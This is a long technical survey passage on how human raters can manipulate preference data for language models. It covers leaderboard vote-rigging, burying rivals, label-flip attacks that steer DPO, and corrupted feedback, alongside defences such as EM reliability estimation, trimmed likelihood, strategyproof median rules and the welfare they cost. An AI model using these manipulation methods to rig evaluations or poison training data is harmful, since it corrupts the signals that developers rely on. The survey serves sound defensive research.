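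*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, published in the same month of 2025, considers only votes that involve the target model. It estimates that roughly a thousand votes can alter a simulated leaderboard. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 votes, but the manipulator needed about 206,000 comparisons to cast them because the model rarely appeared. Limits on how often one person can use the site would make this slow.

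A leaderboard can be fragile even if every vote is sincere. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model's rank can change by up to five places when 10% of votes are poor, whether the voters are malicious or just don't care. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) presents a method that searches for a small set of influential votes, removes them, refits the scores and checks whether the set of top models has changed. As the title indicates, removing very few votes is sometimes enough to change it.

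These studies show how manipulators could act but don't document actual manipulation. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate its rankings. It already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding login and further tests to keep out automated voters.

### Attempts to blunt the effect

One simple defence, which Min and colleagues tested, is to discard any vote against a model that the existing scores strongly favour. Even when they set a strict threshold and removed votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, their more effective strategies still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes against the favourite and doesn't catch false votes on closely matched models.

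Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the voting rule instead. They borrow from the harmonic variant of the Borda count, in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The point differences between low ranks are very small, so changing a rival's position near the bottom of the ballot achieves little. There is some evidence from real elections that this helps. Researchers have documented effective strategic voting in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count. The same tactics seem to have much less effect in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

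This rule requires each voter's full ranking, but a typical user compares only a few pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count is essentially the only points-based rule a developer can calculate from the overall proportion of wins in each pair. Fleisig and colleagues therefore approximate the rule. They rank the models by their head-to-head results, give more weight to wins by highly ranked models, and blend these weights with equal ones.

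They tested the reweighting only against a different kind of manipulation, in which somebody enters extra copies of a third model. The copies help the target model if they usually lose to it but beat its rivals. The researchers' preferred blend cut the largest gain from this tactic from 15 places to 8, but the average gain across models rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. With the harmonic weights at full strength, the average gain was even higher, at 4.39 places. The reweighting therefore seems to limit extreme cases but not ordinary ones. Its effect on strategic votes is still unknown.

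No defence against false votes would stop a user who votes honestly but chooses their prompts strategically. Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 existing comparisons in whichever language suited the target model best, which raised models by up to 15 places. The same could happen in training when raters or users write their own prompts. Someone who wants the model to adopt a certain style could keep asking questions for which that style is better and vote honestly every time.

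### What later rounds add

In online preference learning, each new policy generates more of the responses that have scored well and fewer that have scored badly. A rater who lowers a rival response's score in an early round therefore makes that response appear less often, which gives honest raters fewer chances to correct the score.

Suppose the initial policy produces three styles of response, A, B and C, equally often. Two independent responses to the same prompt will then pair B with another style 44% of the time. In the first round, some raters falsely mark B down, which leaves its score 1 below those of A and C. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, with a drift penalty β of 0.5, the probability of each style is proportional to e^(r/β), so B is now only e^(−2), or 0.14, times as likely as each of the others. The new policy produces B about 6% of the time and pairs it with another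 style only 12% of the time, so evidence that could restore B's score arrives at about a quarter of the previous rate.

When B does appear, however, and an honest rater prefers it, the result is unexpected, so it changes the scores more than an expected one would. With enough rounds, honest raters may well undo the damage. But this could take a long time if the policy almost never produces B, and a developer who stops after a few rounds may release the model before it happens. A developer can speed up the correction by including some responses that the current policy is unlikely to produce, although raters will then spend time on responses that are mostly worse.

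This makes early lies more valuable than late ones and gives a rater who plans ahead a reason to accept a small loss now. For example, they might help a style they dislike in the first round if that keeps a stronger rival out of later comparisons.

The experiments described above don't measure this effect. Min and colleagues note that the pairs Chatbot Arena shows users depend on earlier votes, but most of their simulations draw pairs uniformly at random. The theoretical results of Kleine Buening and colleagues assume a fixed set of pairs. Early misreports should have lasting consequences because of how online training works, but how much they matter in a real training run is an open question.

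### When lying doesn't help

If all the raters like the same response best and the developer simply picks the top-ranked response, no rater gains from a false comparison, even if they disagree about the others. With enough honest data, the pooled fit ranks their shared favorite first, which is the result they all want. But a trained policy usually gives some probability to lower-ranked responses too, so disagreements about second place could still give a rater a small reason to lie.

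A majority vote between two fixed responses is strategyproof, and Kleine Buening and colleagues need at least three options for their general proof about what is lost by ruling out misreporting. But their two-rater example has only two responses, and rater 1 still gains by lying. If rater 1 were honest, they would choose b only 56% of the time, and the developer would infer a mild preference. Rater 1 can therefore gain by pretending that the preference is strong. Limiting the choice to two options protects a developer only if an honest rater would already give the most extreme answer available.

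Burying also requires some knowledge of how other raters will answer, and a rater who guesses wrong can end up with a worse result. Suppose five of ten raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other five C, B, A. If everyone is honest, each response wins ten comparisons. If an A supporter mistakes B for the main threat and falsely says that C is better than B, C gets an eleventh win and comes first, which is the worst result for that rater.

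Leaderboard voters can work out which rival to mark down much more easily than paid raters can, because the site publishes the standings. When Min and colleagues added up to 100,000 votes from other users, which the manipulator couldn't see, the manipulator's gain shrank by only about one place on average. Paid raters normally can't see the reward model's scores or anyone else's answers. In online training, though, they see new responses from the updated policy in every round. If one style keeps becoming more common, they can infer that it is scoring well and work out which rival to mark down.

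## Noisy, adversarial and strategic raters compared

A false comparison can come from a careless rater, a hostile one, or one who has something to gain. Researchers usually study these cases separately and prove a different kind of guarantee for each. A method that works well with one kind of rater can fail badly with another.

A noisy rater errs at random. In the simplest model, every label has the same probability of coming out reversed, whichever response that favours.

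An adversarial rater may report anything, within a budget that is usually a fraction of the data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, use a fairly mild version called Huber corruption. Each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the honest one, so the adversary controls what the bad labels look like but chance decides where they fall. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to inspect the whole dataset and then change any entries they like, up to a fraction ε of the total. (They also call this Huber contamination, although it gives the attacker more power.)

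A strategic rater misreports only when doing so serves their own goal under the developer's rule. If the developer changes the rule, the same rater may become honest.

The harm done by a given share of bad labels depends on how they are produced. Suppose honest raters would choose A over B 55% of the time, and 10% of the labels are bad. If the bad labels are random reversals, A still wins 54% of the comparisons. If they are instead labels replaced at random with votes for B, A wins 49.5% and loses its lead. If an attacker can pick which labels to reverse, A wins only 45%. A strategic rater who prefers A would have no reason to make any of these changes.

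### Estimating who is reliable

The standard method for noisy raters is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels. They assume that each comparison has one unobserved true answer t (the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie). Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the rater answers k when the truth is t. The matrix can describe carelessness as well as habits such as calling everything a tie.

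The developer knows neither the true answers nor the matrices, and estimates both by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current matrices to work out how likely each answer is to be true:

P(t | labels) ∝ π(t) × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …

where π(t) is the overall frequency of answer t and y_j is rater j's label. The maximisation step then re-estimates each rater's matrix, treating those probabilities as fractional counts.

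For example, suppose there are no ties, both answers are equally common, and three raters have current reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B, so A has an 80% chance of being right despite losing the vote. In the next step, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the others for 0.2 each.

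EM never lowers the likelihood of the observed labels between rounds, but it converges to a local optimum, so different starting points can lead to different answers. Multiplying the probabilities together is valid only if raters err independently once the true answer is fixed.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The average reliability score was 0.646. Scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so a low score isn't good evidence that somebody is a bad rater. The researchers also gave less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. With DPO, this raised one small model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult user queries from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of their other results were positive.

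Some of the benefit may come from leaving out disputed comparisons. The method classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, which it drops, while a simple vote classified 12% as ties. Dropping the comparisons annotators felt least sure about raised the first model's score to 45.2%, about half of the gain, but helped less on a second benchmark.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) weighted comparisons by outside signs of reliability, such as English proficiency or fatigue, in six subjective preference datasets. The weighting had practically no effect in four of them and was harmful in two. This doesn't contradict the more encouraging result from Huang and colleagues, who infer reliability from the labels themselves. But the two results do suggest that reliability is hard to define when people judge matters of taste. For example, a rater who sincerely likes short answers will look unreliable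 if most others like long ones.

### A reward for joining the majority

EM has no independent way to check an answer, so it gives raters credit for agreeing with its current estimate of the answer. Hao and Duan prove that this can reward a strategic rater for agreeing with the majority.

In their proof, all workers start with the same reliability, above one half, and all but one answer 1. Suppose there are five workers with a starting reliability of 0.7, and the fifth thinks there is only a 30% chance that 1 is correct. If the fifth worker answers 1 anyway, EM assigns a probability of 98.6% to 1 being correct, and if they answer 0, it still assigns 92.7%. With a neutral prior on each worker's reliability, the fifth worker's estimated reliability becomes 0.66 after agreeing and 0.36 after dissenting. A worker who wants their answers to count for more should therefore agree with the majority,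 even though they think it is probably wrong.

Hao and Duan use a rather odd definition of truthful reporting, in which a worker draws an answer at random according to their belief. The worker in the example would therefore answer 1 in 30% of cases, for an expected reliability of 0.45. By that definition, a worker who is 80% sure the answer is 1 and always answers 1 is misreporting. The lemma is more worrying for the worker in the example, because giving their best guess, 0, earns them the lowest reliability of all. However, a worker can exploit this only if they can predict the majority's answer.

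Honest minorities can be overruled even if no rater is strategic. Hao and Duan describe a group in which one worker is always right and at least two others are always wrong in the same way. The labels are equally consistent with the majority always being right and the lone worker always wrong, or the reverse. Because EM starts from the assumption that workers are right more often than not, it can settle on the majority's answers. The system then has a loss of 1 per round while the best worker has none, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

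### Limiting the damage from a corrupted fraction

Methods for adversarial raters don't require knowing who is dishonest or why. If one contractor supplied 2.5% of the comparisons, a guarantee for ε = 0.025 holds whatever that person did.

Mandal and colleagues first fit the reward function with trimmed maximum likelihood. Given N comparisons, they search for the reward function and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that fit each other best, and ignore the rest. They do this by fitting the reward function, dropping the comparisons it explains worst, and fitting again. Under weaker assumptions about the data, they also keep a set of plausible reward functions and choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

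The guarantee limits how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. With enough data covering every direction in which responses can differ, this limit shrinks almost in proportion to the corrupted fraction ε. With poorer coverage it shrinks only with √ε or ε^(1/4), so halving it requires cutting ε to a quarter or a sixteenth of its value. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) notes that lower bounds for learning from corrupted rewards can be adapted to learning from comparisons.

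These results are not yet ready for practical language model training. They assume that the reward is a linear function of known features, and the limit includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of those features, so it may be too loose to be useful. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

The developer must also supply ε, which is hard to know. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says that more than 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be noisy, and it needs an extra assumption about the data to estimate the fraction. If the developer sets ε too low, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if they set it too high, the method throws away good data.

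Later work removes some of these restrictions. Zhou and colleagues give the first meaningful guarantee under Huber label corruption that isn't limited to linear models. They replace the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the policy gives a response a 99% chance of winning and the response is labeled as the loser, the logarithmic loss is 4.6, while the squared loss is 0.98 and can never exceed 1. A false label that contradicts strong evidence therefore does less damage, but a correct label also has less influence when the policy is confidently wrong, which could slow down the correction.

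*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides earlier robust versions of DPO into two groups. The first group assumes a particular kind of noise, which may be unrealistic. The second is designed for the worst data distribution within some range, which can make it too cautious.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can reverse up to K labels of their choice. They report that earlier research has shown that an attacker can easily steer standard DPO towards a policy of their choosing. Their defence removes the K comparisons whose reversal could affect training most, without trying to identify the false labels. They prove a limit on how far the result can differ from the result of training on clean data, mainly for a simplified class of policies.

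In experiments on three public preference datasets, this defence helped most when the false labels were concentrated among the influential comparisons. But those comparisons are also informative, so removing them biases training even if every rater labels honestly. Reducing their weight instead of dropping them gave a smoother trade-off between robustness and keeping clean data.

### Making honesty the best choice

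Even when the total damage is limited, an individual rater can still gain by lying. In the earlier example with two raters and two responses, rater 1's exaggeration raised response b's share of the pooled comparisons from about 47% to 53%, which put b ahead.

This lie changes only about 6% of the labels, so a developer might try trimmed maximum likelihood with ε = 0.06. Out of 1,000 comparisons, b wins about 528, and the method drops the 60 that fit worst. Since b is now ahead, all 60 are wins for a, so trimming makes the lie more effective by raising b's share to 528 out of 940, or 56%. This is consistent with the theory, which allows an error that grows with ε. When two responses are close, even a small error can change the winner.

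Strategyproofness deals with the incentive directly. Write J_i(π) for the value that rater i truly places on policy π, D_i for that rater's honest data, D̃_i for false data and D_others for everyone else's reports. A training method that turns data into a policy π(D) is strategyproof, in the definition that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, if

E[J_i(π(D_i, D_others))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D̃_i, D_others))]

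for every rater, every false way of answering and anything the others might report. Economists call honesty a dominant strategy in this case, because a rater doesn't have to guess what others will do. The guarantee also needs no budget. It still holds if every rater is willing to lie.

Exact strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare when there are three or more options. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which uses a median of the raters' estimated preferences, only makes the gain from lying small.

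However, strategyproofness doesn't protect against a rater who is willing to accept a worse outcome. Suppose five raters choose between A and B by majority vote. Three value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other two value A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. If everyone is honest, A wins and average welfare is 0.76. If one of A's three supporters votes for B out of spite or by mistake, B wins and average welfare falls to 0.2. That rater's own utility drops from 1 to 0, so the rule is still strategyproof. A bribe could have the same effect, because the definition of strategyproofness counts only how much the rater likes the policy.

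An honest report can be harmful too. If a rater wants the model to give dangerous advice, a strategyproof rule gives them no reason to hide that preference, and their vote counts as much as anyone else's.

### Errors that raters share

Some errors are neither random nor deliberate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer. For example, strained raters might favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If many raters work under similar conditions, their judgements could shift in the same direction.

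Averaging wouldn't remove such a shift. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of preferring a response by δ, the overall probability that raters prefer it rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would otherwise win 50% of its comparisons wins 53%. This raises its fitted Bradley–Terry score by about 0.12 relative to the alternative. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of that response by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

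Shared conditions also make it harder to measure the shift accurately. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels measure the shift only about as precisely as labels from 48 independent raters would.

These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a way to audit for it, but don't measure an effect on any deployed model. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material, but much less among people who rank model responses. A company might also deliberately train a model to be emotionally warm, which could look similar from the outside.

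The hypothesis makes testable predictions. Raters' preference for validating responses should grow with their exposure to distressing content. Only someone with access to the company's records could check this. Affected models should also be unusually validating on prompts about distress or loneliness but not on neutral questions, which outsiders could test. If labels stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, instructions and models, that would count against the hypothesis.

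None of the three standard methods is well suited to a bias that many raters share. EM would probably treat the shared preference as the truth, because it infers errors from disagreement between raters. A strategyproof rule wouldn't help because these raters aren't trying to gain anything. The adversarial model covers any error within its budget, but trimming removes labels that don't fit the rest, so it may miss a shared bias.

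### Telling the types apart

A developer usually can't tell from labels alone why a rater gave them. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a strategic rater as someone who answers according to a false reward function. An honest rater who had that reward function would produce labels with the same distribution, so no statistical test could distinguish the two, however many labels the developer collected.

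Carelessness can also look like a weak preference. In Cai and Li's model of ordinary users, a fully attentive user will choose a language model 60% of the time if its true win rate is 60%. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 will also choose it 60% of the time if its true win rate is 100%. Cai and Li solve this by measuring the win rate separately, which they think would take only a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. If the win rate is known and is the same for all users, their estimates converge to the truth as the numbers of users and answers grow.

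Other checks can distinguish particular types of rater. Repeating a question exposes careless raters who often contradict themselves, although honest raters also waver when two responses are close. Questions with known answers also catch careless raters, but not strategic raters who lie only on certain topics.

To detect bias that comes from working conditions, an auditor needs to know who gave each label, when, and what else that person had recently seen. Public datasets often don't even record who gave each label. HelpSteer2, the second dataset that Huang and colleagues used, has no annotator IDs, so they treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. A position's reliability score may therefore combine labels from several people.

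The most direct test for strategic behaviour would be an experiment like the one suggested earlier for political labels, except that both groups' answers would affect the model and only one group could gain by lying. Careless raters should make about as many mistakes in both groups, and a determined saboteur would probably lie in both. If the groups answered differently on the topics where one of them could gain by lying, that would suggest strategic behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily show which raters were lying.

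| Type of rater | Assumption | Guarantee of the representative method | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Each comparison has one true answer, and raters err independently given that answer | Dawid–Skene estimation by EM converges to a local optimum of the likelihood | It can accept a wrong majority as correct and reward raters for joining it |
| Adversarial | At most a known fraction ε of the data is false, and the rewards and data coverage meet certain conditions | Corruption-robust training limits the policy's shortfall, and the limit shrinks with ε | A rater can still gain by lying within the budget, and the limit may be very loose |
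| Strategic | Raters care only about how much they like the resulting policy | Under a strategyproof rule, no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report | A careless, spiteful or bribed rater can still do serious harm |

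## What guaranteed honesty costs in welfare

Under a strategyproof training rule, no rater ever gains by lying, but the resulting policy can be much worse than the best one. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, such a rule can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare, or 10% with ten raters. More comparisons don't improve the guarantee, because the loss comes from how the rule combines the raters' preferences, not from errors in estimating them.

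This is a statement about the worst case, so a strategyproof rule may do much better on ordinary preferences. (Paying raters in a way that rewards honesty is an alternative, but these results are about rules without payments.)

### Turning an election into a training problem

The proof shows that anyone with a better strategyproof training method could use it to run a kind of election that voting theorists know is impossible.

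An election with k voters and m candidates corresponds to k raters judging m responses to one fixed prompt. A rater values their first choice at 1, their second at 1 − δ for a very small δ, and their j-th choice at δ(m − j) for j ≥ 3. With five responses and δ = 0.01, the values are 1, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Each response has its own feature, so a rater's parameters are their values for the responses.

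The developer trains a policy on these raters' comparisons, and the policy's response wins the election. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the election, because a voter who could gain from a false ranking would correspond to a rater who could gain by answering according to false values.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that don't use chance and let voters rank the candidates in any order. If such a rule is strategyproof and can elect at least three different candidates, it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite. The training method must therefore either follow one rater or be able to produce at most two of the responses.

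Following one rater can greatly reduce average welfare. Suppose the method always follows rater 1 out of ten. Rater 1 ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The policy gives A, which is worth 1 to rater 1 and nothing to anyone else, for an average of 0.1. Response B would have given an average of 0.999. As δ shrinks, the ratio of A's average to B's approaches 1/10, or 1/k with k raters.

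A method that can produce only two responses does even worse. If there are at least four responses, all the raters might agree on a ranking that puts those two third or lower. The policy's average welfare is then close to 0, although a response worth 1 to everybody was available.

### Rules that use chance

A training method may also use chance, and even one that doesn't usually produces a partly random result, because raters' answers are partly random. For this case, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a 1978 theorem by Gibbard. As they state it, every strategyproof rule that uses chance chooses at random among dictatorships and rules limited to two options.

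They then construct an example in which each rater has a different favourite but all of them share a second choice. With ten raters and δ = 0.0001, the shared response is worth 0.9999 to everyone, while each favourite is worth 1 to one rater and very little to the others. A dictator chosen at random picks their own favourite, which is worth about 0.1 on average across the raters. Two-option rules could still select the shared response, so the example includes many responses that might have been the shared one. If there are 100 of them, the two-option rules must give at least one a probability of 2% or less, and that one might be the raters' shared second choice.

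However, this argument's list of rules is incomplete. It omits, for example, a rule that picks a rater at random and then tosses a coin between that rater's top two responses. Raters can't gain by lying under this rule, even though it isn't a lottery over dictatorships and two-option rules. In the ten-rater example, it picks the shared response half the time, for an average of about 0.55.

The 1/k bound is still correct, because a more direct argument proves it without a list of strategyproof rules. That is useful because, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, explicitly describing all such rules for people who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem.

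Suppose each of ten raters likes a different response and values all the others at 0. Whether a rater values their favourite at 1 or at 0.001, they want it to be as likely as possible. A strategyproof rule must therefore give it the same probability whichever value they report, since otherwise they would always report the value that gets the higher probability.

If all ten raters report 0.001, the probabilities of their favourites sum to at most 1, so at least one favourite has a probability of 10% or less. If that rater's true value is 1, the probability stays the same even though nearly all the available welfare depends on it. The rule then achieves a total welfare of at most 0.101, while the best policy would achieve 1.

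Guaranteeing honesty therefore lowers welfare because it requires ignoring how strongly raters feel. A strategyproof rule can't give a rater more influence for claiming to care more than the others, because then every rater would claim to.

### Following a randomly chosen rater

When raters' reports contain no noise and no reward is negative, the developer can reach the 1/k bound by picking one rater at random and training the policy to give that rater's favourite responses. Honesty is optimal because a rater's report matters only if the developer picks them, and then they get whatever they asked for.

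Each of the k raters has a 1/k chance of choosing the policy. Expected total welfare is therefore at least 1/k of what the raters would get if each could have their own favourite policy, and no single policy can give them more than that total. The guarantee is no longer exact when answers are noisy, because the developer might mistake a rater's second choice for their first when the two are close, and the rater could reduce this risk by exaggerating.

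The guarantee also disappears if rewards can be negative. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure utility relative to a model that chooses at random, so a policy that a rater dislikes has a value below zero. They prove that following a random rater can then achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare. An example with ten raters shows how:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
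| Value to each of nine raters | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Value to the tenth rater | −9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 |

C is nobody's favourite, so a randomly chosen rater always picks A or B. The expected total welfare is therefore 0, and the policy achieves none of the welfare available from C.

But this kind of ratio depends on where the scale's zero is set. If every value in the table were 9 higher, the totals would be 90, 90 and 91, and the same rule would achieve 99% of the best welfare. The raters' preferences and the difference in total welfare would not change. The size of the loss in practice therefore matters, as well as the worst-case fraction.

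Some evidence suggests that the welfare loss can be moderate. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a linear reward function to each participant's choices in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Following a random participant lost a limited fraction of the maximum welfare. The loss was smaller in datasets where the average question had a larger majority. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in their strength.

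The language model data came from 2,387 annotators, whose preferences the researchers described with 15 features. Some annotators ended up worse off than under a random model, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total welfare, so it isn't specific to strategyproof rules. The calculations assume that people's recorded choices were honest, so they measure how much welfare is lost under a strategyproof rule but don't test whether the rule would make anyone more honest.

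### Voting on one pair at a time

Following a random rater is one of a larger family of strategyproof rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe for a model that repeatedly chooses between two given responses. The developer holds a separate vote on each pair. The model can always choose the majority's response, or it can choose each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The only requirements are that an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and that the model follows a unanimous vote. A rater's total utility is the sum over all pairs, and a vote on one pair affects only that pair, so lying never helps.

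Choosing in proportion to the votes has the same expected result as picking a random rater for each pair. A single set of model parameters can provably reproduce this result, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to keep a separate model for every rater.

The paper concludes that if raters always choose the response they prefer, with no randomness, the standard method of pooling all comparisons (pooled RLHF) becomes a member of this family and is strategyproof. This seems to contradict the earlier example of burying, in which supporters of A helped it by falsely saying that C was better than B.

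The results differ because the developer uses the scores differently. In the burying example, the policy gives only the top-ranked response, so a small change in the scores can replace B with A. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula, and that users will present the same mix of pairs as in training. Under those assumptions, an A supporter who values A at 10, B at 3 and C at 0 would lose about 0.1 per choice by burying B. The false answer makes the model choose C over B more often, and the supporter loses more from this than they gain from the improvement in A's score.

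Reinforcement learning usually pushes the policy further towards high-scoring responses than this model assumes, which restores the incentive to bury a rival. Raters' choices are also partly random, and Wojtowicz and colleagues find that raters can then manipulate pooled RLHF after all. This fits the earlier finding that a rater can gain by pretending a mild preference is strong.

### Means and medians

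The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median can be strategyproof when people are choosing a single number. His result applies when each person has an ideal value and likes the outcome less the further it is from that value. A mean isn't strategyproof, because anyone can pull it towards their ideal by reporting something more extreme.

Suppose a developer is deciding how formal a model's responses should be. The policy's formality can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and a rater's utility is that formality times a weight that represents their taste. Three raters have weights of −3, −1 and 2. The developer combines these into one weight and picks the best setting for it, which is −1 if the combined weight is negative and 1 if it is positive.

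| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | −3 | −1 | 2 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Rater 3 exaggerates | −3 | −1 | 10 | 2 | −1 |

If the developer uses the mean, rater 3's exaggeration makes the policy formal. Rater 3's utility rises from −2 to 2, while the total for all three raters falls from 2 to −2. If the developer uses the median, the exaggeration has no effect, because rater 3's report was already above the median and stays above it. Rater 3 could move the median only by reporting less than −1, which would lower it when rater 3 wants it higher.

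However, suppose rater 3's weight really is 10. A formal policy would then give a total utility of 6. The median still leads to an informal one, with a total of −6. The developer can't tell a true 10 from a 2 reported as 10, and the median protects against exaggeration by treating both the same way.

In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this protection reduces welfare in a related problem. Each person reports one number, and the developer fits a linear model that predicts the numbers from publicly known features. Each person wants the model's prediction for them to be close to their true number, and the developer wants the total squared error to be small.

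With no features, the developer picks one number for everybody. The mean has the smallest squared error, and the median's error is at most twice as large. For example, if three people report 0 and two report 1, the squared error is 1.2 for the mean of 0.4 and 2 for the median of 0. For a model with d coefficients, Huang, Pan and colleagues give a strategyproof method whose squared error is at most d + 1 times the minimum. The method minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, giving more weight to people whose predictions the model can change more easily. No deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a smaller factor.

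The best earlier guarantee for such methods was a factor equal to the number of people, so this result is a big improvement for large groups. It doesn't contradict the 1/k theorem, because the raters here want a prediction close to their own number rather than a policy they like. The result is most relevant to raters who want the reward estimate to match their opinion.

Randomisation can reduce the welfare loss from guaranteeing honesty, depending on how people's dissatisfaction grows with the error in their own prediction. If dissatisfaction is proportional to the error, a randomised method can keep the expected squared error below twice the minimum, however many coefficients there are. If it is proportional to the squared error, randomisation can't improve on the factor of d + 1.

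There is also a little evidence that the rule affects how honestly people report. Huang, Pan and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more under ordinary least squares, which works like a mean, than under a strategyproof alternative.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median to build a training method that is approximately strategyproof, meaning that a rater may still gain by lying, but only up to a small limit. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has five steps:

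1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons by maximum likelihood. This gives an estimate θ̂_i of rater i's parameters.
2. Draw a confidence set C_i around each estimate, containing all the parameters that are reasonably consistent with the rater's answers.
3. Pick one set of parameters from each C_i and take the median of each weight separately. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks, and collect all the resulting medians in a set C.
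4. Score each policy by the lowest welfare it would have under any of the parameters in C.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The confidence sets are ellipsoids with a radius of about √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. They are narrower for features on which the paired responses differed more often. Considering the worst case in step 4 makes the method less likely to choose a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

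The researchers also assume that a policy can set each feature independently within some range. They call this the hyperrectangle condition because the achievable combinations of features form a box. With perfect information, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature. Honesty is then exactly optimal, for the same reason as in the formality example.

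Estimation errors create a small incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the raters' weights on formality are −3, −0.2 and 2, and each estimate has a margin of error of 0.5. If everyone is honest and the estimates are exactly right, the method can only place the median between −0.7 and 0.3. That range doesn't show whether formality is good or bad, so the method cautiously sets it to 0. If the middle rater instead answers as if their weight were −1, the range becomes −1.5 to −0.5, and the method sets formality to −1. The lie gains that rater 0.2. A rater with a stronger preference would have no reason to lie, because the sign of their weight would already be clear.

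In this example the lie also helps the group, whose total weight is −1.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue more generally that raters who follow a dominant strategy may exaggerate a preference but won't reverse it. They prove that lost welfare has the same limit with these raters as with honest ones.

### How much raters gain and the group loses

With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that rater i can gain by lying is of order

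κ_i √(d/n).

The gain shrinks as the rater supplies more comparisons, halving when n quadruples. The coefficient κ_i measures how badly the rater's data cover the policy they cover least well. For a single feature that a policy can set anywhere from −1 to 1, κ_i is 1 divided by the square root of the average squared difference between the paired responses. If the responses differ by 1 in a quarter of the comparisons and are otherwise equal, κ_i is 2. If they differ in 1% of the comparisons, κ_i is 10, and the developer needs 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

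Guarantees for offline training usually need good data only about the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, because honesty has to be nearly optimal for a rater whatever the others report. A rater's lie, combined with the others' reports, could lead to almost any policy, and poor data about any of them might let the rater gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if honesty only has to be nearly optimal when everyone else is honest, which is a weaker guarantee, the data need to cover only the policy that results from honest reports.

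The average welfare lost compared with the best policy is of order

√(d/k) + k √(d/n),

where the second term also includes a coverage coefficient, but only for the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation errors.

These limits are too loose to help a developer plan a project. With 40 raters and 15 features, each rater would have to supply 2.4 million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1, even ignoring the constants. One of those constants grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, and is about 150 when that reward is 5.

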